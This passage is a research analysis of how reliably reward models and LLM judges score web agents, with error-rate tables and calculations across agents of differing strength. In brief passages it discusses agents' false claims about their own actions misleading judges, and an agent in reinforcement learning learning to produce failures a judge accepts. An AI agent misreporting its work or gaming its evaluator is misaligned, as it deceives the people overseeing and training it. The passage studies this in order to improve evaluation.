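Wizwand's *Web Task Automation on WebArena*, a page that collects published results, lists a success rate of 78.2% for people and 80.4% for the best agent, cotomi Act, as of May 2026. The best agent on that benchmark now succeeds about as often as people.

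The agents in the experiments below are far from overtaking the human experts. The experiments can still show what happens when an agent is stronger than the agents that supplied a scorer's training data, which is a milder change.

### Search with a stronger policy

Xia and colleagues trained AgentRM on attempts by an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They also used it to choose among five attempts by a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and by AgentGen, a weaker agent. Kim and colleagues paired Web-Shepherd with both GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. The last column shows each gain divided by the gap between the unguided score and 100.

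| Reward model | Policy | Without | With | Gain | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentRM | AgentGen | 38.6 | 44.4 | 5.9 | 10% |
| AgentRM | Llama-3-8B | 52.7 | 61.5 | 8.8 | 19% |
| AgentRM | Llama-3-70B | 62.4 | 74.9 | 12.6 | 33% |
| Web-Shepherd 8B | GPT-4o-mini | 23.64 | 34.55 | 10.90 | 14% |
| Web-Shepherd 8B | GPT-4o | 31.52 | 39.39 | 7.87 | 11% |

AgentRM helped the stronger policy more than the weaker one, while Web-Shepherd helped the weaker one more. Xia and colleagues interpret the AgentRM result as weak-to-strong generalisation, in which experience from a cheap agent improves an expensive one.

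Most of that result comes from the three environments AgentRM was trained on, where its gain, weighted by the number of tasks, was 16.2 points for the 70B policy and 7.8 for the 8B. In the six new environments, the gain was 7.0 points for the 70B policy and 9.8 for the 8B. The 70B policy started higher there, at 63.4 against 50.7, and AgentRM closed about a fifth of the gap to 100 for both. The 70B policy may therefore have gained less only because it had less room to improve.

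Another reason the AgentGen result is uncertain is that its unguided ALFWorld score is 29.1 in this experiment and 47.6 in the main one, although its scores in the other eight environments are the same in both experiments. With the higher score, its overall gain would be 2.4 points instead of 5.9.

With Web-Shepherd, GPT-4o-mini solved 18 more of the 165 tasks and GPT-4o solved 13 more. A difference of five tasks is too small to show that Web-Shepherd helps a stronger policy less. Results for single sites are noisier still, but on GitLab, where GPT-4o was already good, it solved 18 of the 32 tasks alone and 15 with the 8B Web-Shepherd.

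A guided agent can do worse than an unguided one when the policy's first choice is usually right. Suppose the first choice is right on 70% of steps, the five candidates include a correct action on 95% of steps, and the reward model picks a correct action 80% of the time when there is one. The guided agent is then right on $0.95 \times 0.80 = 76\%$ of steps, up from 70%. A stronger policy might be right on 80% of steps alone and have a correct candidate on 97%. With the same reward model, it would be right on only 78% of steps, so the reward model has to improve along with the policy to stay useful.

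This may have happened when GPT-4o-mini was prompted to act as a judge. Judging with a checklist, it raised the number of tasks the GPT-4o-mini agent solved from 39 to 40 but lowered the number the GPT-4o agent solved from 52 to 44.

As in the earlier search experiments, scripts and environments determined which attempts succeeded, so neither reward model's result shows whether its scores would match human judgments.

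### Human and judge success rates by agent

AgentRewardBench has human labels for four agents of different strengths. For each agent, Xue and colleagues give the success rate according to the experts and according to the benchmark's best prompted judge, GPT-4o reading the accessibility tree. The table below shows the results on WebArena. The last column is inferred from the other columns and the number of attempts, which was 76 for Llama 3.3 and 78 for each of the others.

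| Agent | Success, experts | Success, judge | Excess (points) | Lowest possible false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 64.1% | 9.0 | 20% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 50.0% | 7.7 | 13% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 52.6% | 19.3 | 29% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 27.6% | 5.2 | 7% |

The excess is the number of failures the judge passed minus the number of successes it failed, as a share of all attempts. For Qwen2.5-VL, the judge passed 15 more attempts than the experts did, so it must have passed at least 15 of the 52 failures (29%).

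The excess credit doesn't rise or fall steadily with an agent's strength. Qwen2.5-VL was the third strongest of the four agents and had by far the largest excess. It also had the largest excess on VisualWebArena, at 13.1 points, but Claude's was larger on WorkArena++. The way an agent writes or moves through a site seems to affect the judge more than how often the agent succeeds.

The excess is also a poor measure of how well a judge copes with stronger agents, because it changes with the success rate even if the judge doesn't. For a judge with false positive rate $f$ and false negative rate $m$, and an agent that truly succeeds at rate $p$,

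$$\text{excess} = f - p\,(f + m)$$

The excess falls as the agent improves and eventually turns negative. Take a hypothetical judge that always passes 20% of failures and misses 15% of successes:

| Agent's true success rate | Success rate the judge reports | Precision | Rejected attempts that really failed | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 39.5% | 0.65 | 93% | 0.60 |
| 60% | 59.0% | 0.86 | 78% | 0.65 |
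| 90% | 78.5% | 0.97 | 37% | 0.43 |
| 97.7% | 83.5% | 0.99 | 11% | 0.16 |

The judge's two error rates are the same in every row. As the agent's success rate rises from 30% to 90%, the judge's precision rises from 0.65 to 0.97 while its kappa falls from 0.60 to 0.43, so a developer would think the judge had got better or worse depending on which metric they tracked. With an agent as good as Handoff, nine in ten of the attempts the judge rejects would be successes. Only the two error rates, measured separately for each agent, show whether a judge has changed.

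### Error rates for six agents

Xue and colleagues publish enough data to work out those error rates for the six agents they tested. At least two people labelled every attempt, and a third settled disagreements. The paper compares these labels with verdicts from WebJudge, the team's own prompted judge. It reports the success rate according to the people, the success rate according to WebJudge, and the share of attempts on which the two agreed.

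People marked Operator successful on 184 of 300 tasks, and WebJudge with o4-mini marked it successful on 175. Their labels differed on 49 attempts. Since WebJudge counted nine fewer successes, it must have made 20 false positives and 29 false negatives. That is a false positive rate of 17% over Operator's 116 failures and a false negative rate of 16% over its 184 successes.

The same steps work for the other agents. Each cell gives the false positive rate, the false negative rate and kappa.

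| Agent | Success, people | WebJudge with o4-mini | WebJudge-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-E | 28.0% | 9% / 26% / 0.66 | 7% / 26% / 0.68 |
| Claude Computer Use 3.5 | 29.0% | 6% / 31% / 0.67 | 5% / 23% / 0.74 |
| Browser Use | 30.0% | 5% / 24% / 0.74 | 4% / 29% / 0.71 |
| SeeAct | 30.7% | 10% / 25% / 0.65 | 8% / 27% / 0.66 |
| Claude Computer Use 3.7 | 56.3% | 10% / 24% / 0.65 | 9% / 21% / 0.69 |
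| Operator | 61.3% | 17% / 16% / 0.66 | 15% / 13% / 0.72 |

WebJudge with o4-mini wrongly judged 7% of the four weaker agents' failures successful (62 of 847), compared with 13% of the two stronger agents' failures (33 of 247). But it missed 27% of the weaker agents' successes and only 20% of the stronger agents'. Kappa was nearly the same for both groups. Each difference in error rates is a little over two standard errors, though the real uncertainty may differ somewhat because all six agents attempted the same tasks.

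WebJudge was more lenient with every agent when it used GPT-4o instead of o4-mini. It counted as successes 14% to 21% of the weaker agents' failures, 28% of Claude Computer Use 3.7's and 37% of Operator's.

WebJudge-7B is a useful comparison because part of it was trained on weaker agents. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model summarises each screenshot and rates its relevance, and a prompted model then reads the most relevant ones and gives the verdict. The Qwen model was trained on attempts by SeeAct, Browser Use and Claude Computer Use 3.5, with ratings by larger models. Its training data included no attempts by Agent-E, Claude Computer Use 3.7 or Operator.

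WebJudge-7B passed 6% of the weaker agents' failures and 12% of the stronger agents', and its errors changed by about as much as the untrained version's. Training on weak agents therefore didn't seem to make the judge less reliable on strong ones. However, only the part that selects evidence is trained, and its standard comes from other models' ratings, so WebJudge-7B isn't trained on demonstrations. A reward model that gives the verdict itself has more opportunity to learn habits particular to its training agents.

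People judged that Yutori's first Navigator, a stronger agent, succeeded on 78.7% of the tasks, but WebJudge passed only 64.7%. WebJudge must therefore have missed at least 42 of about 236 successes, or 18%. If it also passed 17% of the failures, as it did for Operator, it missed about 22%. WebJudge missed a smaller share of successes for Operator than for weaker agents, but that decline doesn't seem to continue with Navigator.

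### A verifier as the reference

For larger tests, Rosset and colleagues replaced human labels with their Universal Verifier. They compared its verdicts on attempts by Fara-7B and GPT-5 with those of each benchmark's own judge.

| Benchmark | Agent | Success, verifier | Success, benchmark's judge | False positive rate | False negative rate | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online-Mind2Web | Fara-7B | 15.8% | 32.2% | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.42 |
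| Online-Mind2Web | GPT-5 | 48.6% | 62.0% | 0.49 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| WebTailBench | Fara-7B | 23.2% | 39.6% | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.49 |
| WebTailBench | GPT-5 | 39.9% | 62.5% | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.31 |
| WebVoyager | Fara-7B | 37.9% | 74.6% | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.33 |
| WebVoyager | GPT-5 | 71.0% | 90.6% | 0.72 | 0.02 | 0.33 |

On Online-Mind2Web, the benchmark's judge, WebJudge, appears to pass more than twice as large a share of failures when the agent is GPT-5. But the verifier determines which attempts count as failures, and when checked against human labels of Fara-7B's attempts, it missed 31% of successes and passed 8% of failures. If WebJudge correctly passes a success that the verifier missed, the table records a false positive. A stronger agent has more successes for the verifier to miss and fewer real failures, so missed successes make up a larger share of the failures in the table.

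Rosset and colleagues do not estimate the size of this effect, but a short calculation can. Suppose the verifier's error rates are the same for both agents. If it passes a share $v$ of attempts, the true success rate is

$$p = \frac{v - 0.08}{1 - 0.31 - 0.08}$$

This gives 67% for GPT-5 and 13% for Fara-7B. The share of the verifier's "failures" that are really successes is $0.31\,p/(1 - v)$, or 40% for GPT-5 and 5% for Fara-7B.

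Suppose also that WebJudge passes 85% of real successes, whether or not the verifier has missed them. To match the 0.23 measured on Fara-7B, it must then pass 20% of real failures. With the same error rates, its apparent false positive rate on GPT-5 would be

$$0.40 \times 0.85 + 0.60 \times 0.20 = 0.46$$

The measured rate was 0.49, so a judge that had not changed at all could produce 23 of the 26 points of the rise.

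The estimate depends heavily on the verifier's miss rate, which comes from fewer than 20 successful attempts, labelled by annotators who had seen the verifier's verdicts. At a miss rate of 15%, 15% of GPT-5's "failures" would actually be successes, and at 45%, 76% would be. The miss rate is 62% under the labels annotators gave before seeing the verdicts. That rate can't apply to GPT-5, because a verifier that missed 62% of successes could not have passed 48.6% of GPT-5's attempts unless it also passed most failures. Either those early labels were too generous, or GPT-5's successes are easier to recognise than Fara-7B's.

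The calculation also assumes that the two judges make mistakes independently, which looks wrong. If the verifier passed 8% of Fara-7B's failures, about 21 of the agent's 47 "successes" would be failures, and WebJudge should have rejected most of them, but it rejected only 8 of the 47. The judges probably pass many of the same failures, so they may miss many of the same successes too. If WebJudge passed only half of the successes that the verifier missed, the calculation would account for about 10 of the 26 points.

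In the human-labeled sample from WebTailBench, the verifier missed 32% of successes and passed 1% of failures. The same calculation predicts a rise from 0.25 to 0.37, which is half of the observed rise to 0.49. The other half could come from subtler failures by GPT-5, or from the verifier missing more of GPT-5's successes than of Fara-7B's.

Xue and colleagues' results also suggest that much of the change comes from the reference labels. They tested the same o4-mini version of WebJudge on Online-Mind2Web against human labels, and its kappa was about the same for agents near 30% success as for agents near 60%. Its false positive rate was at most 17% against their labels, but 40% against the human labels for Fara-7B. That gap, which could come from the different annotators or from differences between Fara-7B and the other agents, is larger than any effect of agent strength among their six agents.

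### Subtler failures or clearer successes

Stronger agents may fail in ways that are harder to see. Xue and colleagues found that 57.7% of Operator's errors were wrong or missing filters and sorting. It often got numerical ranges and dates wrong. An agent that sets a price limit of $60 instead of $50 ends on a page that looks almost like the right one. Weaker agents more often repeated an action or stopped early. Even a crude judge can catch an agent that runs out of steps, but on some benchmarks stronger agents run out of steps less often. On WebTailBench, 17.0% of Fara-7B's attempts never finished, compared with 7.7% of GPT-5's.

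This should especially worry developers of demonstration-trained models. Most of Web-Shepherd's rejected actions came from small models, so it had few chances to learn what nearly correct actions look like. Peng and colleagues put more believable mistakes into their training pairs, which may help.

Web-Shepherd and WebArbiter both take the agent's own account of its actions as input, which is another risk. OSU NLP Group tells developers to leave the agent's final response out of WebJudge's input because false claims in it cause many false positives. A stronger agent may make fewer false claims, but the ones it makes may be more convincing.

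However, a capable agent may leave better evidence. When Operator rechecked its filters, the correct settings appeared in more screenshots, which gives more evidence to a scorer that reads the whole attempt but not to one that sees only the last screenshot. Xue and colleagues tested Autonomous Evaluation, a method that uses only the last screenshot, with o4-mini. It agreed with people on 80% to 86% of the weaker agents' attempts, but on only 68% for Claude Computer Use 3.7 and 73% for Operator, whose attempts often ran to more than 100 screenshots.

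The rise in false positives could also come from harder tasks. A stronger agent solves the easy ones, so the tasks it fails are harder on average and may be harder to judge. Steel.dev's breakdown by difficulty suggests that this shift is modest. From SeeAct to Claude Computer Use 3.7, the share of failures that are on easy tasks falls from about 16% to 6%, and the share on hard tasks rises from 33% to 38%.

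Both effects seem to occur in the six agents that Xue and colleagues tested, where the judge passed more of the stronger agents' failures and recognised more of their successes. Which effect matters more depends on how the judge is used. A developer selecting training data cares about the share of real successes among the attempts the judge passes, and this share still rises as the agent improves. Even with GPT-4o as the judge, about 80% of the Operator attempts it passed were real successes, compared with about 72% for SeeAct. Accepted failures do more harm in reinforcement learning, because an agent that finds a kind of failure the judge accepts can learn to produce more of it.

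### What a direct test would need

None of the studies above compares a demonstration-trained model's scores with human labels on agents better than its demonstrators, though such a test may exist elsewhere. WebJudge-7B comes closest, but it learned from other models' ratings.

Much of the material for a direct test is public. OSU NLP Group releases the human label for each task and WebJudge's results, and Steel.dev reports that TinyFish, an agent scoring 90.0%, has published all 300 of its runs. A researcher could run Web-Shepherd on a weak agent's and a strong agent's attempts at the same tasks, choose a threshold for success using the weak agent's attempts, and apply the same threshold to the strong agent's. Using the same tasks would reduce the effect of differences in task difficulty, and using labellers who hadn't seen any scores would avoid the problem in the Universal Verifier's labels.

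The strongest agents fail too rarely for 300 tasks to give a precise estimate of a reward model's false positive rate. Handoff failed only seven, and if a reward model marked two of those as successes, its true false positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 71%. Collecting 100 failures at that success rate would take about 4,300 attempts. Harder tasks would produce failures sooner, and some could be tasks that people also fail, to test reward models where no demonstration exists.
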